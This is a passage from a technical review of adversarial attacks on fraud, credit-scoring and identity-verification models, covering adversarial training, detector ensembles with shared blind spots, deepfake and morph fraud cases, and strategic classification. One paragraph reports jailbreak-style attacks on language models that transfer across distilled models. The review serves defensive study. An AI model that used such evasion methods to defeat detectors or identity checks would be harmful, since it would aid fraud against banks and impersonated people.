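Each mutable feature now counts as $x_j - \epsilon$, which is −0.1 in this example. Adding weight to $x_1$ therefore makes the disguised fraud look safer, while adding weight to $u$ still helps to catch it. Across many payments, putting weight on a mutable feature helps only if frauds differ from honest payments on that feature by more than the thief can change it. If the bank has no informative feature like $u$, training can't improve the model by moving weight to one.

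Adversarial training is harder for real payments because the thief alters raw fields, while the model sees features computed from them. For example, changing one payment's amount also changes the card's average spend. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) therefore recalculates these features after each attack during training. On real card payments, this prevented performance drops of about 30%.

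### Training decision trees

Many fraud models are made of decision trees, which have no useful gradients. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above \$50, so a slight change in the amount either crosses the threshold or has no effect.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) changes how a decision tree's splits are chosen. Ordinary training tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates the classes. The paper's method finds the records within $\epsilon$ of each threshold, which an attacker could push across, and scores the split as if the attacker had moved them in the most harmful way. In the paper's ten-point illustration, ordinary training picks a split that is 80% accurate with no attack but can fall to 0% under attack, while the robust method picks one that is 70% accurate whatever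 the attacker does.

Checking every combination of pushes would take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation. *Treant* (2019) writes the min-max objective directly into the choice of split, which takes much more computation. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several such methods on up to 10,000 records from each dataset. Treant could not finish on the IEEE-CIS online payments within their 48-hour limit. The other methods gave these results:

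| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues' method, boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Chen and colleagues' method, random forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| GROOT, a fast robust forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Robust boosting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

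GROOT appears to add robustness with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy is a risky measure here. A model that gives every payment the same answer can't be fooled, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models came close to doing this on the fraud data. Recall would show whether the robust forests still catch fraud. The attack was also stronger than intended. The researchers chose its size to defeat an ordinary forest on about a tenth of the records the forest had classified correctly, but here it defeated the forest on almost nine-tenths.

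A simpler approach is to run a black-box attack on the trees, add the altered records to the training data and retrain. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this for cybersecurity classifiers with Square Attack, adding altered copies equal to a quarter of the original data. Accuracy on unaltered data fell by 0.001, but accuracy under a different attack, ZOO, fell from 0.977 to 0.928. ZOO estimates gradients by making small changes to the input. This was nearly useless before retraining because the trees' output is flat between steps, but retraining smoothed the steps, so ZOO could estimate useful gradients.

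The allowed changes can also reflect what each one costs the attacker. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses these costs to choose the trees' splits. On Twitter spam, one of its best models was 10.6 times as robust against an adaptive attacker.

### Four attacks on a credit model

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues at the University of Twente tested how adversarially trained credit-scoring models handle attacks that differ from those used in training (*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, 2026). They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three models: logistic regression, a neural network, and a transformer adapted to tables.

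They used four attacks. FGSM and PGD could move a numerical feature by up to a tenth of its full range. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves a record across the model's decision threshold. Salt-and-pepper noise randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

The attacks could change only six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. Including card balance and credit use is generous to the attacker, since lenders normally get these from a credit bureau. The attacks also changed income and debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income, so some altered applications may not have been feasible.

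For each model, the team trained one version on unaltered data and five on blends of 80% unaltered and 20% altered records. One of the five combined the attacks. The table gives the transformer's area under the ROC curve, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
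| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on either FGSM or PGD protected equally well against both. It did not protect against random corruption, where the FGSM-trained transformer scored slightly below the one with ordinary training. Mixed training came first or close to first in every test. It also gave the neural network its most even results. Logistic regression gained less, and on salt-and-pepper noise it scored 0.858 with mixed training and 0.861 with ordinary training.

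The team repeated the experiments on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. This dataset was about a tenth of the size and harder to predict, with areas under the curve of about 0.70 before any attack. FGSM cut the ordinary neural network's area from 0.698 to 0.588, while salt-and-pepper noise cut it only to 0.690. FGSM training again protected against PGD but made almost no difference against noise. Mixed training again gave the most even results across attacks, but FGSM or PGD training did better against those two attacks, scoring 0.81 to 0.83 compared with 0.76 for mixed training.

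### An attack that seems to help the lender

The strangest result in the table is the FGSM-trained transformer's score, which was 0.901 on honest applications and 0.980 on falsified ones. The model apparently became much better at spotting defaulters when they lied. A capable attacker would not have raised the score, because they could always leave an application unchanged.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable features by a fixed amount, and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. This is plausible, but the paper does not report whether the team recomputed the test attacks to target each retrained model.

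The logistic regression results suggest that the team did not compute a new attack against the retrained model. With FGSM training, logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered applications and 86.8% under FGSM. In a linear model, a new attack that tries to make a defaulter look safe can only lower the risk score or leave it unchanged, so the share caught cannot rise. The team most likely reused alterations computed against the ordinary model, though a coding error could also have produced the pattern. If the alterations were reused, the 0.980 applies only to a fraudster who is still targeting the lender's old model.

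The team also appears to have altered only the defaulters' data, since the share of good borrowers each model approved was identical with no attack and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The alteration itself therefore marked an applicant as a defaulter. In practice, some people who will repay also exaggerate their income, so altered data would be a less reliable sign of default.

Kurakin and colleagues found a similar effect in images and called it label leaking. When they trained and tested a model on images altered with FGSM, its accuracy on the altered images rose well above its accuracy on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true label to choose how to alter each image, so the alteration contains some information about that label. They recommended testing with attacks that do not use the true label.

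They also reported that the effect vanished with attacks that take many steps, presumably because the alterations are more varied. The Twente scores rise under PGD as well, but PGD was nearly the same attack as FGSM there. In a linear model, the gradient keeps the same sign at every step, so 40 PGD steps of 0.01 move each feature to the same limit of 0.1 that FGSM reaches in one. The two attacks gave identical scores for logistic regression. Hiding the true label does not always prevent leaking, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed leaking without it.

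This affects how much we can conclude from each result. The protection that FGSM training gives against PGD is weak evidence of protection against new attacks, because the two attacks made nearly the same alterations. The damage to the ordinary models is credible, since the attacks seem to have been aimed at them. The weak protection against salt-and-pepper noise is also credible, because that noise doesn't depend on the model. The Prosper replication can't resolve this because it used the same method, and its scores rise in the same way.

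Single-step training can also create false confidence without any leaking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that a model can learn to distort its error surface so that the gradient at a record no longer points towards changes that cause errors. An attacker can often get around this by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on single-step attacks classified 73.9% of images correctly under the largest single-step attack. Under the strongest multi-step attack of the same size, its accuracy was 1.5%, barely better than the 0.7% of a network without adversarial training.

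*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020) attacked a major bank's real system for judging overdraft requests and produced thousands of valid applications that fooled it. The attack failed after adversarial training on those applications. The training fixed a real weakness, but the result doesn't show how the system would perform against an attack that searches differently.

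### What robustness costs in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a model sometimes has to give up accuracy on unattacked data to resist attack. A simplified version of their example has one sturdy feature, which indicates the right answer 95% of the time and which no attacker can flip, and a hundred independent weak features. Each weak feature averages 0.3 for frauds and −0.3 for honest payments, with a standard deviation of 1.

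One weak feature predicts fraud poorly, but the average of all hundred has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker can lower each weak feature by 0.6, disguised frauds look exactly like honest payments on all hundred of them. A model that has to catch these frauds can rely only on the sturdy feature, and its accuracy drops to 95%. More data would not help, because the weak features are informative until somebody attacks them.

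TRADES, a widely used training method from 2019, turns this conflict into a setting that the defender can adjust. As Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it, the method splits the error into a part for accuracy on unaltered records and a part for the gap between the model's responses to unaltered and altered ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big].$$

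Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $D$ measures how far the output moves, and a larger $\beta$ makes the model more stable but less accurate. Kapdi (2026) reports in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* that this kind of training significantly improved the robustness of fraud models on the IEEE-CIS data.

Published estimates of how adversarial training affects accuracy on unaltered images range from a large loss to a small gain, partly because studies defend against attacks of different strength. Kurakin and colleagues' network lost only 0.8 percentage points but had almost no resistance to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 8 points but became much more resistant to attack. Training against a stronger attack can also reduce accuracy while adding little protection. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned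 But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a stronger training attack cut accuracy on unaltered images from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a demanding set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy with unaltered inputs also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit reader improved, with its error on unaltered digits falling from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages a model from memorising its examples, which helps when labelled data is scarce but can hurt on a large dataset that the model already struggles to fit. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image models with ordinary ones of the same design and still found a substantial loss of accuracy, which varied by dataset.

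Finally, overall accuracy can hide losses from adversarial training. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that their more flexible models did not have to sacrifice performance on unaltered data, and FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on that data from 0.824 to 0.846. However, the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. In a test set of about 62,600 applications, that means approving about 900 more defaulters and refusing about 2,300 fewer good borrowers. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed, so the lender could have made much the same trade-off by raising the original model's threshold. An average can also hide a larger loss for particular groups of customers.

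### New attacks and forgotten ones

A model trained against one kind of attack can still fail when that attack is slightly stronger than in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit reader withstood changes up to the size used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that size. Kurakin and colleagues found that training at one fixed size gave robustness only at that size, so they drew a random size for each example. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also trains on a range of strengths, including no attack. The accuracy of one of its CIFAR-10 networks fell gradually, from 92.1% with no attack to 80.4% at a quarter of the maximum strength and 43.5% at the maximum.

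Training against changes of varying strength doesn't prepare a model for a different kind of change. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier method made decision trees harder to fool with changes to a few features, but easier to fool with other kinds of change, including small changes to every feature.

If a bank retrains its model only against the newest attack each time one appears, the model can become vulnerable to older attacks again, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the linear example, suppose the bank uses Model B, which relies on $u$, and thieves find a way to lower $u$ by 0.6, perhaps by taking over customers' accounts. The fraud's score falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and it gets through. If the bank now trains only against this attack, weight shifts back to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The bank may end up with Model A, which catches the new attack because it ignores $u$ but misses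 the old one.

Training on both attacks can produce weights that work against either one alone. With weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the fraud scores 0.7 before any attack and 0.1 after either one, so the model still catches it. But a thief who uses both tricks together lowers the score to −0.5. No choice of positive weights would catch that payment, because the thief can now shift every feature by more than its own value.

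*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how to defend image models against a sequence of new attacks. Its method replays old attacks while fine-tuning on new ones, and adds a penalty based on how far an attack moves the model's raw output scores. The penalty somewhat reduces the model's forgetting of earlier attacks. The paper suggests measuring how similar a new attack is to known ones to decide whether to fine-tune, train from scratch or add another defence. This approach depends on a monitoring system that can detect new attacks and reproduce them for training. A card issuer, for example, may have no examples to train on until cardholders complain.

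## When do extra models and extra checks help?

A bank that cannot train one model to withstand every attack can add more models or other kinds of checks, so that an attack has to get past all of them. How much this redundancy helps depends mostly on whether the added checks miss the same attacks as the first model.

### The arithmetic of combined detectors

Suppose a bank has three fraud detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of honest payments. The bank blocks a payment if any detector flags it. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, all three miss an attack with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so 0.1% of attacks succeed.

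Now suppose that 5% of attacks lie in a blind spot that all three share. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a share $q$ of the remaining attacks, where $0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$. That makes $q$ about 0.053, and together the detectors miss

$$0.05 + 0.95q^3 \approx 0.0501$$

of all attacks. This is about 5%, fifty times more than before. A fourth detector, or a tenth, would not bring the figure below 5% if it had the same blind spot.

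The any-alarm rule also adds up false alarms. With independent mistakes, the bank blocks $1 - 0.99^3$ of honest payments, or about 3%. It could instead wait for two alarms out of three, or for all three. For the bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 2,000 of them fraudulent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Frauds missed, independent detectors | Frauds missed, shared blind spot | Honest payments blocked |
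|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 200 | 200 | 9,980 |
| Any alarm | 2 | 100 | 29,642 |
| Majority | 56 | 115 | 297 |
| All alarms | 542 | 384 | 1 |

The any-alarm rule nearly eliminates fraud when the detectors are independent. When they share the blind spot, it catches only 15 more frauds each day than the majority rule while blocking over 29,000 more honest payments. The all-alarm rule improves when the detectors share a blind spot, because detectors that miss the same attacks also tend to catch the same ones.

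The last column assumes that false alarms are independent too, which is optimistic for the majority rule. A customer's first purchase abroad may trigger all three detectors. If their false alarms coincided completely, every rule would block 1% of honest payments.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies groups of models that perform about equally well on the same data. It proves that the chance of an attack fooling a majority vote of these models falls exponentially as the group grows, provided that the models' failures are independent or only weakly correlated. If each model misses 10% of attacks independently, a majority vote of three models misses 2.8%, five miss 0.9% and seven miss 0.3%. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that fool most of the models at once, so a defender can't assume that their failures are only weakly correlated.

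### Why models share blind spots

Models trained on the same payments share the same features and labels. If a fraud looks ordinary in every feature, no algorithm can detect it from those features alone. If cardholders never report some type of fraud, every model learns to treat it as honest. So it is unsurprising that Fok and colleagues' attack carried over from a logistic regression to a random forest, or that averaging three models helped so little in FraudBench.

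He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They took three detectors of altered images, designed by separate teams, and rejected an image if any of the three raised an alarm. Their attacker knew the whole system and searched for a small change that would fool the image classifier while keeping the highest of the three alarm scores,

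$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x),$$

below the alarm level. Once the highest score is low enough, the other two are as well, so the attacker can treat three detectors as one.

Fooling the classifier without any detectors took an average distortion of 0.11, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixels. With all three detectors in place it took 0.18, which was still too little for a person to see. He and colleagues then built attacks against each detector separately and tried them on the others:

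| Attack built against | Fooled the pixel detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's last hidden layer, added little because attacks on either of the other two detectors nearly always fooled it too. Attacks built against the density detector fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time, so an extra detector can still stop an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

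The paper also describes an attack on a group of specialist classifiers whose votes were supposed to split on altered images. The attack needed 81% more distortion than one against a single classifier, but it succeeded on every image and made the specialists vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The images were small and the attacker had full knowledge, so the results describe a worst case.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer defences called purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. An attack built using one purifier was tried, without further adjustment, on others that worked by filtering, compression or diffusion. It succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although it could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. All the purifiers fed the same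 classifier, which could have helped the attack to transfer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness as the smallest number of distinct inputs that together fool a chosen fraction of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For a group of six models, the score is 1/6 if one input fools them all and 1 if each model needs its own.

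Networks that differed only in their random starting point scored lower on handwritten digits than networks that also differed in design and training. Three copies of a fraud model trained from different random seeds therefore provide poor redundancy.

The same team then tested language models, using inputs designed to draw out harmful answers, and found that training models on a shared teacher's outputs made them fail in more similar ways. After the team fine-tuned eight models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the average number of attacks needed to break all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1. In a group of six, the average fell only from 3.3 to 3.1, but further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 1.7. In a third group, of ten small models, the measure of shared robustness fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so testing each model separately would have understated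 the change.

This count matters most across an industry. If many banks buy models descended from the same teacher, an attack that works on one bank is more likely to work on the others. The danger is narrower for a single bank that stacks its models under the any-alarm rule, because one input has to get past all of them.

Combining models can still help against attacks that nobody has tailored to the combination. Combining several algorithms improved the results in NIST's 2023 test of 82 algorithms for spotting masks, printed photos and other fakes shown to a camera, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. An ordinary ensemble may be worth its cost against the many fraudsters who reuse old tricks.

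### Checks that use different evidence

Three models that read a payment's amount, time and merchant will all miss fraud that those fields don't reveal. A confirmation request in the cardholder's banking app checks whether the person paying has the cardholder's phone. A thief who can disguise the payment at cost $c_1$ must then also take over the phone at cost $c_2$, so the fraud is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds $c_1 + c_2$. A third model reading the same fields may add almost nothing to $c_1$.

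Two checks can look different and still depend on the same evidence. A useful test is whether one action by the attacker could satisfy both. Remote identity verification, in which a person proves who they are from home, shows how easily this happens. A new bank customer typically photographs a passport and takes a selfie, and the bank may run several checks:

| Check | What it tests | What can still get through |
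|---|---|---|
| Document check | Whether the passport or card is genuine | A good forgery |
| Face match | Whether the selfie and document show the same person | A look-alike, or a photo blended from two faces |
| Liveness test | Whether a live person is in front of the camera | Fake video fed in place of the camera |
| Injection detection | Whether the video comes from a physical camera | A mask or screen held up to a real camera |
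| Cryptographic credential | Whether the customer's device holds a registered secret key | An impostor who obtained the credential |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer notices | A fake that looks real to people |

The liveness test and injection detection each catch attacks that the other misses. But an impostor whose forged passport carries their own photo could pass both, as well as the face match, because a live person who matches the photo is in front of a real camera. Catching this impostor then depends on the document check.

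A customer must usually pass every check, so the any-alarm rule applies here too. If five independent checks each stop 2% of honest applicants, together they would stop 9.6% of them.

### How well the separate checks work

The document check is a weak foundation. The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* calls the results of the document round soberingly poor. Most products could match a selfie to a document photo, but the effectiveness of liveness tests varied widely.

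Face matching is less reliable when the impostor resembles the victim. For the median product in the same programme, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between people picked at random, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. A fraudster with many stolen documents can use the one whose owner looks most like them instead of picking one at random.

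An earlier round of government liveness tests shows how much the choice of product matters. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems stopped every attack. Against faces shown on screens or printouts, the median system missed 2% of attacks and one missed 88%. Results also varied with the type of smartphone.

Even a 2% miss rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 38 attempts would produce at least one success with probability

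$$1 - 0.98^{38} \approx 0.54.$$

Attempts are rarely independent, though. A trick that works once will probably work again, and one that the system can detect may fail all 38 times.

Vendors' accounts of these tests need careful reading. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports Identy.io's claim that its product let through 0% of attacks, the best result among 18 liveness systems. Paravision (2026) says its own product in the same round beat the best active system on both security and ease of use. Active systems ask users to do something, such as turn their head. Identy.io's product was an active system, and no product can beat an error rate of zero, so the two companies must have used different measures or meant different rivals.

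Injection detection has less independent evidence behind it. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues recommend it to verify that images come from a physical camera and not from a generator. The vendor ADVANCE.AI claims in *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud* that its software stopped all 600 injection attacks in a controlled test. If real attacks were random draws from the same collection, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The test sets no limit on the success rate of an attacker who studies the software and invents a new method, because such an attack is not a random draw from that collection.

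Deepfake detectors look for signs that AI generated or altered an image. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that benchmarks measure whether a detector can classify media, while buyers need evidence that it prevents deception. A detector could do well on stored clips and still fail to stop a fraudster in a live call.

Compression is one reason laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The vendor Shufti says compression often strips out the fine textures and camera noise that detectors rely on, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti warns that lab‑tested deepfake tools are failing in the real world*. Shufti's product reportedly flags a deepfake only when seven independent tests agree, which, taken literally, is the all-alarm rule. If each test independently caught 90% of deepfakes, all seven would agree on only $0.9^7$, or 48%, of them.

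### One fake that passes several checks

In June 2026, an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that the court found 47 accounts, and that criminals used them for scams in which callers pose as bank staff. The court also ordered the man to pay the bank more than €13,000.

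For some applications, he submitted a selfie that blended his face with the face on a stolen identity document, and for others he altered the photo on the document. Blending works because a face matcher accepts two images that are similar enough, and a blend can resemble both people in it. NIST warns that these blends, called morphs, can fool both people and face recognition systems. If a morph gets onto a genuine document, such as a passport, the document check has no tampering to detect, and both people can use the document.

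Specialised morph detectors are improving, but face recognition is not getting better at resisting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A more accurate face matcher therefore cannot replace a separate morph check.

DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports that the scheme came to light through a crude mistake in one application, which paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The bank had already opened that account when an internal signal led it to investigate, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The bank's process had therefore accepted a mismatch that most people would have noticed at a glance.

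A live video call with staff is harder to fool than an automated selfie check, but a suspect arrested in Murcia, Spain, in August 2026 allegedly tried to fool such calls 38 times, using the identities of more than 30 real people. Police say he held up forged identity cards while software changed his face on screen to match their photos, and used coloured lamps to imitate the cards' security features. These details come from Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA que utilizaba*.

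The deepfake setup targeted the document check, the face match and the human reviewer together. It could also defeat a liveness test that asks people to move or speak, because a live person could respond. Then the software lagged, and the issuer's security staff saw the man's real face for about a second. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) notes that police have not said how many attempts succeeded, so the case provides little evidence of how often the checks worked. Defenders also can't count on lag, since faster software would remove it.

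Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that injection detection could have stopped the Murcia scheme. That is plausible, because the altered video had to replace the camera's own picture somewhere. Investigators also used evidence unrelated to faces, tracing the suspect's communications and payments to more than 320 phone lines on 24 mobile devices. Changing a face on screen doesn't hide that supposedly unrelated applicants share a device.

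### Cryptographic credentials

A cryptographic credential checks whether a customer's device holds a secret, rather than how the customer looks. With a passkey, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it sends to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a fresh random message $m$. The device returns a signature $s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m)$, and the bank uses the public key to check that $s$ matches $m$. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an old login because the next message will be different.

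A perfect copy of the customer's face does not help an attacker produce $s$. A panel led by the Better Identity Coalition said that deepfakes can imitate a video, voice or identity card but cannot yet fake public-key cryptography (Biometric Update, *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services*).

A passkey shows that a returning customer has the same credential as before, but it doesn't show who first registered it. A mobile driving licence carries data signed by the authority that issued it, so a bank can check a new customer's name and date of birth without judging a photograph of a plastic card. This removes much of the document check's weakness, provided the authority gave the licence to the right person.

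The Murcia suspect was allegedly attacking that step to get certificates that would let him sign documents electronically as other people. If he had obtained one, every signature he made with it would have passed the mathematical check, and the bank or shop receiving it would have had less reason to doubt it than a selfie. Strong credentials therefore lead attackers to target the office or video call that issues them.

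Account recovery creates a similar problem. Suppose a bank requires a passkey but lets customers who have lost their phones register a new one with a selfie. If the checks fail independently, an attacker who must pass both succeeds with probability $m_1 m_2$, the product of their miss rates. An attacker who needs to pass only one will choose the easier check and succeed with probability $\max(m_1, m_2)$. With miss rates of 0.01% for the passkey and 2% for the selfie, requiring both gives the attacker a 0.0002% chance, while allowing either gives 2%, so the passkey adds no protection against an attacker who can claim to have lost a phone.

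### What a human reviewer adds

The effect of human review depends on which cases people see. Reviewers who see only the cases a model flags cannot catch the attacks it misses. They can usefully release honest customers, but they will also release some attackers. If the model flags 90% of attacks and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the pipeline stops 72% of attacks. This pipeline follows the all-alarm rule, with a person as the second detector. To find what the model missed, reviewers must also see some cases that it passed, or take part in every check, as the staff did in Murcia.

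Reviewers' capacity limits both arrangements. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a day and sends 5% of them to reviewers, who spend six minutes on each. That takes 50 hours a day. If a new kind of deepfake makes the automated checks less certain and the share rises to 15%, the bank needs 150 hours. Without extra staff, reviewers would have only two minutes per case, even though the fakes had improved. Shufti also says that unreliable detection leads to longer manual queues, though it has an interest in selling better detection.

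Fatigue makes the problem worse, and the rarity of fakes probably does too. If one case in 200 is fake and a reviewer handles 70 a day, they see a fake about once every three days. Reviewers spend most of their time approving honest people, so they get little practice at spotting fakes and can easily stop looking closely. A bank can measure this by slipping known fakes into the queue and recording how many its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

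Human reviewers also see much the same evidence as the software. They might notice that a man's selfie doesn't belong with a woman's passport, but given NIST's warning about morphs, a careful blend can get past both the reviewer and the software. NIST (2025) describes how agencies can use morph detectors and face recognition alongside trained staff, and gives guidelines for what to do once a detector or a reviewer flags a possible morph. A person can add the most during that follow-up, by getting evidence that the applicant didn't supply. A reviewer can ask the issuing authority whether the photo matches its own records, or call the supposed customer on a number that the bank already had.

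## Can a defence make attacks unprofitable?

A forged passport, a stolen phone and a convincing fake face all cost money, so a bank can make attacks unprofitable without stopping every one. Suppose a fraudster buys an account for \$42 to push through a \$200 payment, and loses the account if the payment fails. The attack is profitable only if it succeeds more than 21% of the time, because 0.21 × \$200 = \$42. The bank can deter this fraudster by pushing the success rate below 21% or by making accounts more expensive.

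To use this idea, a defender needs to know what attacks cost. For the IEEE-CIS online payments, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* assumes that a thief pays \$0.10 to disguise a device, \$0.20 to change email domain and \$20 to get a different type of card. At these prices, an attack on one undefended neural network made an average profit of \$125.

The value of the payment matters too. A new \$20 card is worth buying to steal \$2,000 but not to steal \$10. The paper therefore gives the simulated attacker a separate budget for each record during adversarial training:

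$$\varepsilon(x) = \max\big(0,\; g(x) - \tau\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack and $\tau$ is the smallest profit that the attacker would accept. This concentrates protection on valuable payments. Training with one budget for every record was less reliable against attackers who seek profit, and on home-loan data it sometimes let them earn more. The defender doesn't need exact costs, since a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs. But defenders who greatly underestimated the attacker's budget left a large profit on the table.

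### When people know the rule

Honest people also change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices pupils with many books at home do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

In their model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule. People then respond as a rational attacker would, making whichever change benefits them most after accounting for the money and effort it takes, or no change if none is worth it. The decision-maker picks the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. Because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions, Hardt and colleagues don't rely on secrecy.

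The best rule may set the bar above the score that makes someone qualified. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people who score 50 or more are qualified, but the published bar is 52. Suppose acceptance is worth \$200 and each extra point costs \$80. Someone with 49 points gives up, because three more points would cost \$240. People with 50 or 51 points pay \$160 or \$80 to reach the bar. Every decision is correct, but some qualified people have to pay to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) notes that this burden can fall unequally when some groups face higher costs than others.

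Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a near-optimal rule for one family of cost functions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this family unrealistic because, for any two records, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the costs of changing behaviour instead of assuming them. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that tracked how they used their phones, much as some digital lenders do. They then paid participants to change particular habits and recorded how much those habits changed. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than the variation in call length.

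The team then built rules that relied less on habits that were easy to change, and offered rewards to people the app classed as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rules worked, ordinary models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the robust ones lost about 8%.

Some of the changes people make to get a better decision are worth encouraging. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as one that affects both. A borrower who invents an income is gaming the lender's model, while one who pays off a debt may become more likely to repay. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a lending rule that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering what causes repayment.

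According to earlier work described in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), people will choose improvement only where it costs less than every way of gaming the system. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids sorting features into causes and non-causes by assuming that the link between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. That assumption is plausible when a borrower pays off a debt, but not when a borrower reports a false income.

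### Ignoring a feature some of the time

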